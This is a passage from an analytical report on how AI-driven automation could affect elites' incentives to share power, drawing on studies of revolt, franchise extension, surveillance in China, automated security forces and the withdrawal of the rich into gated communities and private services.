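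These results give the owners of robots little reason to worry, because radical-right parties usually blame immigrants or foreign competition for lost jobs, and few propose taking the machines into public ownership. AI also threatens lawyers and programmers, whom Turchin considers more dangerous to those in power than factory workers. The studies of robots can't show how these professionals would vote, because robots mostly replaced factory workers.

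Expecting to lose jobs to AI doesn't seem to change people's politics much either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of American adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. But in three experiments in Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), reading about the threat from automation made American workers more worried about jobs without changing their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Anil Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, gave Americans different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy. Even forecasts that it would happen within a few years did little to increase support for retraining or a basic income.

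People may respond more strongly to actual layoffs than to forecasts. In *Labour market shocks and the demand for trade protection*, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) asked Americans what the government should do about a factory that was about to lay off its workers. Support for government action generally rose sharply, though people often preferred limits on imports to payments for the workers. A calm public today is weak evidence that people would stay calm if AI took their jobs. It does suggest that voters are unlikely to demand protection in advance, when they have the most power to get it.

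These experiments all measure opinions, so they don't show whether people would strike or use violence. Few people would admit to a researcher that they would do either, and whether they do usually depends on what their friends and neighbours are doing.

### The 2026 backlash against AI

A few people have already turned to threats or violence. On 10 April 2026, someone firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI chief executives and investors (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). In June, police were looking for a woman they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

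Treating this as a revolt against inequality would be a mistake, because someone might want to kill AI executives and investors either because of their wealth or out of fear that AI will destroy humanity. The accused man's state of mind is also at issue. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July.

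The other incidents Ellis and colleagues describe are no clearer. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. Another man, who had applied for a job there under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children. He described this as punishment for a theft, which sounds more like a personal grievance than a political one.

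Opposition to AI is much broader than these cases, and most of it is peaceful, such as calls from both left and right to halt new data centres. But people object to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise as well as jobs, so even a large protest movement wouldn't necessarily be about who owns the machines.

A few threats can affect elites even without a mass movement. Ellis and colleagues report that technology executives are reconsidering their personal security and how they talk about their products. Tighter security would reduce their contact with other people. If Carvalho is right that elites care mainly about the people they deal with, violence could encourage the withdrawal that the attackers might have hoped to prevent.

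### If most people lost their work

None of these studies covers a country where most people had permanently lost their work. Among rich countries, the nearest case is the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers and nearly a third of German workers had no job. Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt, who introduced public pensions and unemployment insurance, while in Germany Hitler came to power. Similar levels of unemployment can therefore have very different political results. Even then, most people in both countries had jobs, and the unemployed could reasonably hope to find work again.

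Extrapolating the statistical results to a much more unequal society produces precise-looking numbers that mean little. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make incomes at least as unequal as wealth is now. If that raised a democracy's income Gini to 0.85, it would have roughly a two in three chance of being in a period of erosion in any given year, under Rau and Stokes' simplest formula. But South Africa, the most unequal democracy in their data, was far less unequal than that, so nobody knows whether the formula would still hold.

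Poor countries have more civil wars, and there are at least two explanations for this. Fearon and Laitin mainly blame weak states, while Collier and Hoeffler emphasise that poor people give up little by joining a rebellion. These explanations have been hard to tell apart because countries with poor people usually have weak states too. AI could change that by creating a very rich state where many people have no wages. Such a state would be fairly safe from civil war if Fearon and Laitin are right, but on Collier and Hoeffler's account, rebels could recruit almost anyone.

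Oil states are a partial test, since their governments can be rich while many of their people are poor. Fearon and Laitin found that countries that depended heavily on oil exports had about twice the risk of civil war of otherwise similar countries. They suggest that rulers with oil money don't need to build the large administration that collecting ordinary taxes requires, and so know less about what happens in villages. Oil wealth also gives people a reason to fight for control of it.

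A state funded by taxes on AI companies would be even more valuable to seize, and its rulers would have just as little need to tax ordinary people. But if AI could watch every street and read every message, they wouldn't need tax inspectors to know what was happening in the villages. The risk of rebellion would then depend less on how many people were angry than on whether they could organise without being caught.

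## Whether the threat of revolt still wins concessions

Elites who expect to lose everything in a revolution may give up part of what they have to prevent one. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that poorer men in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden got the vote mainly because elites wanted to prevent revolution. If this is right, people without wages could still have leverage, but only while revolt remains a credible threat.

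### Why a promise of money may not be enough

Rulers who face an angry crowd may prefer to offer money rather than votes because they can stop paying later, but the crowd knows this too. A lost war or a bad harvest can bring people onto the streets, but after a few months they run out of money, get tired or go back to work, and the rulers can then break their promise. The vote is much harder to take back, so it works as a guarantee of future transfers.

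Acemoglu and Robinson conclude from this that workers organised well enough to threaten the government nearly every year don't need the vote. The government has to keep paying them, so they can believe its promises. This may be why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France widened the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to the paper, but their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) reaches a similar conclusion about promises with a simpler model, and adds the option of repression.

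### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which the poor receive 30 and the elites 70. A revolt would destroy half of output and leave the poor with the remaining 50. If $\theta$ is the elites' share of income and $\mu$ is the share of output that a revolt destroys, revolt pays when:

$$\theta > \mu$$

Here 0.7 is greater than 0.5, so the elites have to respond. A transfer of 20 would give the poor as much as a revolt would, if they were sure of receiving it. If the elites keep their promises only with probability $p$, they must offer a larger transfer, $T$:

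$$T \geq \frac{(\theta - \mu)Y}{p}$$

Here $Y$ is output. (This version leaves out the waste that taxes cause, which the book includes.) If $p$ is 50%, the elites must promise 40. But suppose that taxes can take at most 30 from them, or about 43% of their income, because they would hide the rest. Then no promise is big enough, and they have two options left:

- **Share the vote.** The poor majority takes 30 every year, so the poor end up with 60 and the elites with 40.
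- **Use force.** Repression costs everyone a fraction $\kappa$ of their income, so the elites keep $70(1-\kappa)$.

For the elites, repression is cheaper than sharing the vote if it costs less than 43% of all income. If it costs less than 29%, it is also cheaper than a transfer of 20 that everyone believes they will make. If it costs half of all income, repression would leave the elites with only 35, so they share the vote.

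### How AI could change the result

The table starts from this case, with promises kept half the time and repression costing half of income, and then changes one number at a time.

| Change | Poor's income after a revolt | Elites' best choice | Poor get | Elites keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Share the vote | 60 | 40 |
| Repression costs 10% of income | 50 | Repress | 27 | 63 |
| A revolt destroys 75% of output | 25 | Concede nothing | 30 | 70 |
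| A revolt destroys 20% of output | 80 | Repress | 15 | 35 |
| The poor's income falls to 5 | 50 | Repress | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Elites keep 80% of promises | 50 | Promise a transfer of 25 | 50 on average | 50 on average |

AI could make repression cheaper by replacing police officers and informers. Owners who need workers also lose output when the police shoot or jail those workers, and automation would remove that cost.

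A revolt would destroy more output if the rebels couldn't run what they captured. Peasants who seized an estate knew how to farm it, but people who seized a data centre might find that its owner had erased the models or locked the robots from abroad. In the example, the elites can ignore any revolt that would destroy more than 70% of output.

Captured machines might instead keep working without their old managers, so a revolt would destroy less and rebels would have more to gain. Yet this leaves the poor worse off in the example. A revolt would now bring them 80, while sharing the vote would bring them only 60, so the elites have no peaceful way to stop them.

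Falling wages have a similar effect. At an income of 5, the poor have little to lose, and even the highest possible tax would give them only about 46. In Acemoglu and Robinson's full model, elites are most likely to share the vote when inequality is moderate. Few people want to revolt in very equal societies, while elites in very unequal ones have so much to lose that they prefer force. They suggest this helps explain why elites in El Salvador and apartheid South Africa resisted sharing the vote for so long. The book reports only tentative statistical support for this pattern, but if the pattern holds, extreme inequality caused by AI would make peaceful concessions less likely.

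Strikers can win concessions without taking anything over, because an employer will pay up to what a strike would cost. In Korinek and Suh's model, a walkout by half the workforce does far less damage once machines can do nearly every task, so strikers could hope to win much less.

Several of these changes would probably happen together. Suppose the poor receive 5 out of a total output of 100, and a revolt would destroy 75% of output. The poor would still gain by revolting, and the elites could buy them off at an average cost of 20, keeping 75. But if repression cost the elites 10% of their income, they would keep 85.5 by repressing the poor instead. They would buy off the poor only if repression cost more than about 21% of their income.

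Rebels could win concessions by making repression more expensive. AI might help them plan attacks, break into government computers or build cheap drones. Governments would have the same tools and usually more computing power, but they would have to protect every power line and data centre, while rebels could choose which one to attack.

The model makes revolt look easier than it is, because it assumes that a revolt always succeeds if enough people join and that people have good personal reasons to take part. In reality, most people would rather leave the risk of facing the police to others. On the other hand, the basic model assumes that repression always works, although armies have sometimes refused to carry it out.

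### The Reform Act of 1832

When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, proposed widening the vote, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Politicians may exaggerate such dangers to win over opponents, so the speech alone doesn't show that fear caused the reform.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the threat of revolt wins concessions by studying the Swing riots, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines. Most of the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies, and compared the counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform.

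Each additional nearby riot raised that share by about 0.47 percentage points, after adjusting for earlier election results and local conditions. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. Places that later had riots did not vote differently in 1830, which suggests that they weren't already more favourable to reform. The riots had spread along the roads from a village in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used travel time from that village to isolate differences in exposure unrelated to local politics. This method gave larger effects.

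Using their most cautious method, Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the reformers' gain in 1831. Their own figures suggest 38%, since the reformers' average share rose from 42.9% to 56.6% and the riots account for about 5 of those 14 points.

This is good evidence that fear of revolt can change how privileged people vote, but the rioters gained little from it. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and farm labourers remained excluded. The government sent troops against the rioters, hanged 19 and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The elites extended the vote to the middle class, who might otherwise have led a revolution, and used force against the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson's original model can't explain this, because in that model a reform that leaves the poor in a minority guarantees them nothing. Their book adds a middle class to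 cover such cases.

Fear also mattered less at another stage of the same reform, a House of Commons vote in March 1831 that the bill passed by 302 to 301. In another study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members of parliament more than violence did. Urban riots had some effect, but rural riots had none. Some members also supported the bill because their areas would gain seats. With a majority of one, any of these influences could have been decisive.

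The later reforms, in 1867 and 1884, gave poorer people much more. The government then made schooling free and introduced pensions and unemployment insurance. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, partly because of the First World War. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

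### Elites who widened the vote for their own reasons

A rival explanation is that the right to vote spread because some members of the elite expected to benefit. If so, ordinary people might keep political power even after revolt became hopeless.

The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that a wider electorate pushed politicians to spend money on things that benefit everyone. Suppose a town has £100 to spend and 100 adults, ten of whom can vote. A sewer would be worth £12 to every adult, but a politician can win by giving six of the voters nearly £17 each instead. If all 100 adults could vote, the same money split among a bare majority would come to less than £2 each, and the sewer would win. The ten original voters would also be better off, with £12 each instead of an average of £10.

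The elite have this motive to share the vote only if they need the sewer. If they had their own clean water and the sewer were worth £3 to each of them, they would do better to keep the vote to themselves. AI might therefore weaken this motive too by making it easier for rich people to live without public services.

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels focus on newly rich groups that lack political power. They argue that nineteenth-century industrialists demanded parliaments that could restrain the state because they feared that the aristocrats who ran it would take their property. Today's AI companies might likewise want courts and elections to protect them from a grasping president. But the industrialists mainly wanted power for themselves. Newly rich groups may demand protection for property without caring whether unemployed people can vote, and they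 could also make a private deal with the president.

Acemoglu and Robinson had already rejected a simpler version of this account, in which parties widened the vote to win elections. They point out that the British Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the next election. The reform had added far more voters in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, than in the countryside. But party leaders can miscalculate, and the defeat doesn't rule out the motives that Lizzeri and Persico or Ansell and Samuels describe.

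Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that fear of revolution doesn't explain everything. British women won the vote in 1918 and 1928, although the suffragettes' bombs and broken windows never threatened to overthrow the state. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this mainly to changing social values, and suggest that values could matter more here because giving women the vote did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. This offers some hope that in a world of abundance, where supporting everyone might cost elites very little, they might do it even if they didn't fear revolt. However, women were also half the population and did work that the country depended on during the First World War.

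### Why Oman shared its oil money

Oil states are a closer comparison to an automated economy because their rulers can grow rich without most people's labour. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) ask why some of these rulers build schools and clinics anyway.

A rebellion seems to explain why Oman's government spent oil money on public services. Left-wing rebels in the southern province of Dhofar, supported by neighbouring South Yemen, fought the government from the 1960s until the mid-1970s. The sultan needed foreign help to defend himself. Qaboos overthrew his father and became sultan in 1970, then fought the rebels while spending oil money on public services. Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, faced no comparable mass movement, and the country's oil income went mainly to a small group around him.

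Two countries can differ in many ways, so Eibl and Hertog also compared countries around the world before and after they faced threats of this kind. They found that the threats led to more welfare in oil-rich countries, but only when the rebels wanted to take over the central government. This fits the theory, since a ruler stands to lose only part of his income to secession but all of it to revolution.

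Oman's public services also outlasted the rebellion by decades, which is encouraging given the objection in *The Intelligence Curse* that a regime could return to repression once the danger had passed. Omani rulers may have kept the services because they feared another revolt, or because the services were popular and hard to withdraw. Protests in 2011 led the government to promise tens of thousands of jobs, so the public still had some leverage.

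But Oman's rebels could hide in the mountains, and they could have sold the oil if they had won. People in an automated economy might lack both advantages. Oil is worth nearly as much to whoever captures the wells as it was to the previous owner, but an AI company's owner might be able to make its systems useless to rebels.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether AI already helps a government prevent unrest. They took reports of protests in China from a database that software compiles from the world's news, and matched them to government purchase contracts. The data covered 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts between 2013 and 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

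Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. The economists tested whether it worked by using the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day and the police can't control the weather. Good weather increased protests less in places that had bought more of this AI. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, so the spending that followed unrest helped to pay for better AI.

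The study is strong evidence that facial recognition reduces reported protest, but it is less clear how much the technology reduces discontent or the danger of a national uprising. A local government that buys cameras may also censor more news, which could leave some protests out of the database. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial-recognition AI from China, particularly in years of unrest.

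Surveillance could have a large effect even if it stopped only a few people. Suppose that one person in a town of 100 will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, a third will join if there are two, and so on. Everyone ends up protesting, unless the police identify the first protester and arrest that person at home, in which case nobody does. The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who join them.

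China also shows the limits of surveillance. In November 2022, people in many cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to resign. Cameras had not prevented the protests, although the police used phone data to trace participants. Within weeks, the government dropped most of its restrictions. The protests may only have hastened that decision, because the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy. But the lockdowns had made millions of people angry about the same thing at the same time, as a sudden loss of most jobs might.

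### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

A government that has identified every protester still needs someone to stop them. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers fired on crowds one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In Germany, mutinies in the navy and army helped force a transition to democracy in 1918 and 1919. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, used the army against demonstrators in December 1989, but it changed sides, leaving him with only the secret police.

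A refusal to obey orders doesn't always spread. Seven months before Ceaușescu fell, Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities arrested him, and his troops went in under other officers.

Soldiers are presumably more willing to disobey when they think the government is about to fall anyway, so mutinies are both a cause and a result of successful uprisings. But the way people protest also seems to matter. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. One of their explanations is that soldiers are more likely to side with a peaceful crowd, which may include their own relatives, than with people who are shooting at them.

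Automated forces would remove this advantage. Suppose a crackdown needs 100 officers to pass on an order, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing. There is an 87% chance that at least one will refuse, and others may follow. If one person could send the same order to 10,000 drones, nobody else could refuse it. Protesters would then have no soldiers to win over, and if they turned violent, they would face machines that don't get tired or frightened.

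This would happen gradually. Drones need people to repair, arm and update them, and those people could refuse to work. But long before replacing humans completely, a ruler could rely on a few thousand well-paid loyalists, as many dictators have relied on presidential guards. Automation would let this group control a much larger population. It would also create a new weakness, because rebels who broke into the drones' control system might disable or capture all of them at once.

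Soldiers' loyalty matters in established democracies too, even though citizens already have the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy lasts partly because people build parties and other organisations that they will fight to keep. But the vote can protect people only if elites can't easily abolish it. In the worked example, voters take 30 a year from the elites, who would gain from a coup that cost them less. Coups are risky partly because the troops may not cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow, but a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

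A legislature could try to preserve this protection by requiring police and military machines to refuse orders such as firing on unarmed crowds or arresting elected representatives. Courts and opposition parties would need to inspect the software, and no single official should be able to change it. Such a rule would be much easier to pass while the government still depended on human soldiers, because a ruler who already had an obedient automated army could ignore it.

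## How far the rich already live apart from everyone else

Rich people have a selfish reason to defend public services they use, even if they don't fear a revolt. A banker whose children attend the local public school will probably complain if it gets worse, and poorer families benefit if the complaint works. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how this protection can fail. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit gives a company a reason to improve because it loses money when customers leave, but a tax-funded service may lose little, and the people who leave first are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad although its customers could switch to lorries. He feared that declining public schools would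 lose "highly quality-conscious parents" in the same way, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*.

Econlib replies that the effect depends on who leaves. In the American South of the 1950s, some of the most vocal white parents wanted to keep the schools segregated, and those schools might have been better off if those parents had left.

In 1991 Robert Reich, later US labor secretary, applied a similar argument to a whole class of people. He wrote of a "secession of the successful", in which the best-paid fifth of Americans stopped supporting shared institutions and spent the money on their own guards, pools and road repairs, according to Evan McKenzie's chapter in *Land and the City* (McCarthy, Ingram and Moody, 2015). The libertarian writer David Boaz replied in *Opting Out of Government Failure* (1995), disagreeing with Reich about who was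 to blame.

Reich accepted in a later OpEdNews column that much of what is public had become so shoddy that people who could afford private alternatives chose them. Bad services can drive people away, and their leaving can make the services worse, so improving services may also bring people back. In *Quantifying the Supply Response of Private Schools to Public Policies*, Dinerstein and Smith found that after a school-funding reform in New York City, small private schools were more likely to close if a nearby public school had gained money. An extra $1,000 per public school pupil raised the chance of closure within six years by 4.8 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

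### Why the option to leave can do harm

Hirschman and Reich wrote mainly about services. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2026) extend the argument to jobs in *Employment and Community*, reasoning that a manager who lives among her workers has to face them outside work.

Their model alternates between work and community life. On weekdays, managers employ workers. At weekends, everyone can contribute to the community, for example by keeping the streets safe, running clubs or helping neighbours. This takes time and energy and mostly benefits other people, so selfish people do it only if they would otherwise lose something. Workers who don't contribute may stop hearing about jobs, since people recommend neighbours they trust. People in town may avoid managers who treat workers badly.

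Each threat makes the other stronger. Good jobs give workers a reason to contribute, their contributions make community life more valuable, and managers then have more to lose by making the jobs worse.

In an invented example, a day's work produces $60 for the manager and costs the worker $30 in effort. If occasional checks catch half of those who shirk, the worker needs a reward of $60, because a shirker would still collect it half the time. Cameras that cost $15 per worker catch three-quarters of shirkers and reduce the necessary reward to $40. The manager can also provide part of the reward as favours, such as flexible hours, which cost her $8 but are worth $20 to the worker.

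| Per worker, per day | Trusting management | Strict management |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $40 | $40 |
| Value of favours to the worker | $20 | $0 |
| Worker's gain after effort | $30 | $10 |
| Cost of favours or cameras | $8 | $15 |
| Manager's profit | $12 | $5 |

Both sides do better with trust. But the manager does the favour only after the work is finished, and no court would make her do it, so she could save $8 by breaking her promise. When trusting management is the more profitable kind, as it is here, she keeps the promise only if:

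$$\mu e \leq \delta (B - \gamma)$$

Here $\mu$ is the number of workers she employs, $e$ is the cost of a favour, $B$ is what community life is worth to her, and $\gamma$ is the value of her best alternative, such as a gated estate with a private school. The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight she gives to the next period compared with the present one.

Suppose she has 100 workers, $\delta$ is 0.9 and community life is worth $1,000 to her. Breaking her promises would save her $800. If she has no alternative, losing her place in the community would cost her $900, so she keeps her promises. If a gated estate worth $300 to her opens nearby, that loss would be only $630. Her workers realize that she would now break her promises, so they stop believing her and she has to buy the cameras. Her daily profit falls from $1,200 to $500, and each worker loses $20. She is worse off because she can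 move to the estate, even though she never does.

In the full model, people also put less effort into the community when they have better alternatives, so $B$ falls. If the alternatives become good enough, managers leave and total welfare drops suddenly. Beyond that point, an even better estate benefits the managers without harming the workers further.

Automation reduces the number of local workers that each firm needs. If the manager in the example needs only 60, breaking her promises would save her just $480, which makes her easier to trust. But people in the town have less chance of a good job, so they have less to lose by neglecting the community. If community life is worth only $500 to her as a result, exclusion would cost her $450, less than she would save by breaking her promises, and trust breaks down. If it is still worth $700, trust survives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore conclude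 only that automation can make both managers and workers worse off.

They also leave out the profit that the machines earn. With that profit, an owner could lose the trust of a whole town and still gain far more than they lost. This case matters most for elite withdrawal. If machines did all the work, owners would have no employees to treat well or badly. Neighbours could still shun the owners, but this would no longer protect anyone's wages.

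In the simplest version of the model, without favours, a profit tax makes trust easier to sustain because it reduces what managers gain by being strict. This is an unusual argument for taxing profits. When favours are added, the tax could also weaken trust.

### Managers who live among their workers

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main example is Hormel, a meatpacking company in Austin, Minnesota. Managers and workers there drove each other's children to school and sat in the same pews at church. Rayce Hardy, a meatpacker's son, recalled that bosses in other disputes could go to church without "having somebody spit on the back of your head".

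Hormel cut wages anyway, though close ties may have made the cuts more painful for the managers. Its chief executive, Richard Knowlton, came from Austin himself, and argued that the town would keep its jobs only if the company modernised. When workers went on strike in 1985, the company reopened the plant with replacement workers, and the governor sent the National Guard to keep order.

Anchor Hocking, a glassmaker in Lancaster, Ohio, had five chief executives in the 82 years before a 1987 takeover, and all of them lived in the town. None of the six who ran it between 1987 and 2004 did. Many residents believed that the new owner had told managers to live elsewhere so they would find it easier to make cuts. There is no evidence that it had, and an outside owner might have made the same cuts wherever its managers lived.

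Studies of many companies give better evidence. Andrea Bassanini and colleagues found signs that employers avoid layoffs at sites near their headquarters, especially where people are likelier to notice. One French construction boss told them that after he fired a former colleague, the man refused to take the boss's son to a football match. Scott Yonker (2017) found that when an industry is in trouble, companies cut fewer jobs and less pay at sites near their chief executive's birthplace. In Denmark, employees are more satisfied at firms whose chief executives live locally, particularly if the employees' and chief executive's children go to the same school.

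Fear of being shunned could explain these results, but managers may also like the people they know, or understand nearby sites better. The visibility result supports the explanation based on fear. The birthplace result fits affection at least as well, since many chief executives no longer live where they grew up. Affection might last even if the rich and everyone else stopped depending on each other, but a boss who behaves well only to avoid being shunned could stop once he moved to a private estate.

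Either explanation requires some contact, and most owners of large companies have never had much with their workers. If a company has 100,000 employees in 200 towns, its chief executive can live in only a few of those towns. The protection that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe was probably weak for workers in the other towns long before AI.

### How separate the rich are now

Americans are more segregated by income than they were in 1970. Sean Reardon and Kendra Bischoff found that the share of families in large metropolitan areas who lived in middle-income neighbourhoods fell from 65% in 1970 to 40% in 2012. Part of the apparent increase in segregation since 2000 arose because the Census Bureau began using smaller samples, in which random error makes neighbourhoods look more different than they are. Reardon, Bischoff and two colleagues corrected for this in 2018 and found that segregation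 among families had risen half as much since 2000 as earlier work had suggested.

Private communities, where owners must join an association that charges fees, makes rules and looks after shared property, have grown much faster. McKenzie reports that the United States went from about 10,000 of them in 1970, with 2.1 million residents, to 323,600 in 2012, with 63.4 million residents, or about a fifth of the population. Most are much less exclusive than the name suggests, because the count includes ordinary blocks of flats. In 2001, only 5.9% of American households said they lived in a walled or fenced neighbourhood, and 3.4% lived in one that controlled entry, according to figures in Glasze (2005).

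Rich people's wish to live apart is only one reason private communities have grown. Some local governments require developers to build new housing as private communities, because the residents then pay taxes for services the government doesn't have to provide. McKenzie also finds that case studies give mixed results on whether private communities increase segregation by income.

There is even less sign that rich families are increasingly choosing private schools. About one in ten American pupils attends one. Richard Murnane and Reardon (2018) found that between 1968 and 2013, the share of high-income children who attended private elementary schools stayed fairly stable, while the share of middle-income children who did so fell substantially. Rich children in private schools therefore have fewer middle-income classmates than they once did. Many rich families instead buy a house near a good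 public school, which also separates their children from poorer ones.

Security guards outnumbered police officers in the United States by the 1990s (Blakely and Snyder 1998). Recent Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show roughly 1.2 million guards and 800,000 police officers and detectives. These numbers are weak evidence of how separately the rich live, because many guards work in shops, offices and hospitals that everyone uses.

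Contact between neighbours has declined only slightly. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who had spent at least one evening in the past year with someone from their neighbourhood fell from over 75% around 1980 to slightly under 70% in 2019. The share who said that most people can be trusted fell much further, from about 40% in 1975 to just over 20% in 2022. Both measures cover the whole population, and ordinary surveys reach too few billionaires to show how they live.

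### Do people who leave stop supporting public services?

Busemeyer and Iversen (2020), in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives*, use a simple model to explain why they might. The state taxes everyone's income at a rate $t$ and spends the money on services that everyone receives equally. A person with income $y_i$, in a country where the average income is $\bar{y}$, has a level of well-being of:

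$$W_i = \ln[(1-t)y_i] + \alpha \ln(t\bar{y})$$

The first term is the benefit from income left after tax, and the second is the benefit from public services, which people value more when $\alpha$ is higher. $W_i$ is highest when the tax rate is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Income doesn't appear in this formula, so rich and poor people want the same rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, for example, everyone wants a tax of 20%. With an average income of $50,000, this funds $10,000 of services per person.

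If people can buy the same services privately, someone who earns $200,000 would pay $2,000 for each extra percentage point of tax and receive only $500 worth of services, when the same money would buy $2,000 worth privately. This person would now rather pay no tax and spend $40,000 on private services. People with below-average incomes still want the tax, so private alternatives create a conflict between rich and poor that didn't exist before.

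The change may also make some rich people more willing to support a basic safety net. When all services are public, well-off voters dislike benefits that go only to the poor, which they pay for but don't receive. Once they have private insurance, they prefer such benefits to universal ones, which cost more. They still want some protection in case they become poor, and private companies don't sell good insurance against that. Busemeyer and Iversen report that survey data from up to 20 rich countries in 2006 support this prediction. Where private options are well developed, income divides opinion less if public benefits go mainly to the poor. This support may not extend to a minimum income after automation, because it comes from people who can imagine becoming poor, and the owners of an automated economy would have little reason to fear that.

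In *Is there a 'Secession of the Wealthy'?*, Costa-Font and Jofre-Bonet (2008) used a survey of 15,000 people in Catalonia to test whether buying private health insurance changes attitudes to the public health system. Residents must help pay for the public system through their taxes, and can use it even if they have private insurance. Almost 9% of those who had bought private insurance wanted the public system "completely changed", compared with about 5% of everyone surveyed. People who already disliked the system may have been more likely to buy insurance, so Costa-Font and Jofre-Bonet used statistical methods designed to separate the two effects. They concluded that having private insurance did reduce support for the public system, and they cite British studies with similar findings.

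The Catalan result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Over 90% of people with private insurance did not want the public system completely changed, and some of those who did may have wanted a better-funded one. The survey is also more than 30 years old.

Other studies have found little sign that private provision erodes support for public services. Busemeyer and Iversen cite work on Spain by Inés Calzada and Eloísa del Pino (2008) and on Sweden by Jonas Edlund (2006), which found that public services remained widely popular. But another Swedish study, by Anna Bendz (2015), found that people who had used private alternatives were more likely to favour further privatisation. Private options may therefore change their users' views while the public as a whole still favours public services.

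People can also stop campaigning for public services without changing their opinions of them. In a study by Mann and Rogers, summarised by the National Education Policy Center, even the most committed parents entered a lottery for better schools every year instead of campaigning for their neighbourhood school. A survey asking these parents whether they supported public education would probably not have shown this.

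Very rich people can leave a service and still influence it, which Hirschman's unhappy parents mostly could not do. A billionaire whose children have never attended a public school can pay for a campaign to cut or increase public school budgets. If most of the very rich would use their influence to lower taxes, other people might be better off with the very rich out of politics too.

### How close this comes to withdrawal

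Hidden Hills, near Los Angeles, was already a gated community with a private homeowners' association when its residents made it a city in 1961. The Wilson Quarterly's *America, The Gated?* describes the two governments it has had ever since. The public one inspects buildings, issues licences and provides security. The residents used California law to help them live apart, but they still relied on government.

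Private security often depends on the public police as well. The American Prospect describes exclusive golf communities in Florida that rewarded police officers with free golf. Homeowners' associations rely on the courts to enforce rules about fees or fences when a neighbour refuses to comply.

Gated communities also need gardeners, cleaners, nurses and guards, most of whom couldn't afford to live there. The residents still pay taxes. The top 1% of American taxpayers paid about 40% of federal income tax in 2022, so even if they used no public services, they would be paying for a large part of everyone else's. Most of the separation so far is social. It protects rich people somewhat from crime and bad schools, but has barely weakened their economic and legal ties to the rest of society.

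AI could turn some of this separation into withdrawal. Robots could replace the gardeners and guards, and AI tutors could replace the teachers. An estate without human staff would more closely resemble Carvalho's self-supplying household, although its owners would still need supplies and someone to recognise their claim to the land. The number of gated homes therefore gives little warning of full withdrawal. Falls in the number of people who work in them and in the taxes their owners pay would be better warning signs.

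AI might also bring some people back to public services. Reich's successful fifth is far larger than the elite in this report, and most of its members live on salaries. If AI reduced someone's income from $200,000 to $25,000 while the average stayed at $50,000, an extra percentage point of tax would cost that person $250 and provide $500 in services. In Busemeyer and Iversen's model, this person would switch from opposing the tax to supporting it. Many of these people would be the kind of professionals Turchin warns about, and they would have a new reason to defend the schools and hospitals they had left.

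## Private refuges and whether they would work

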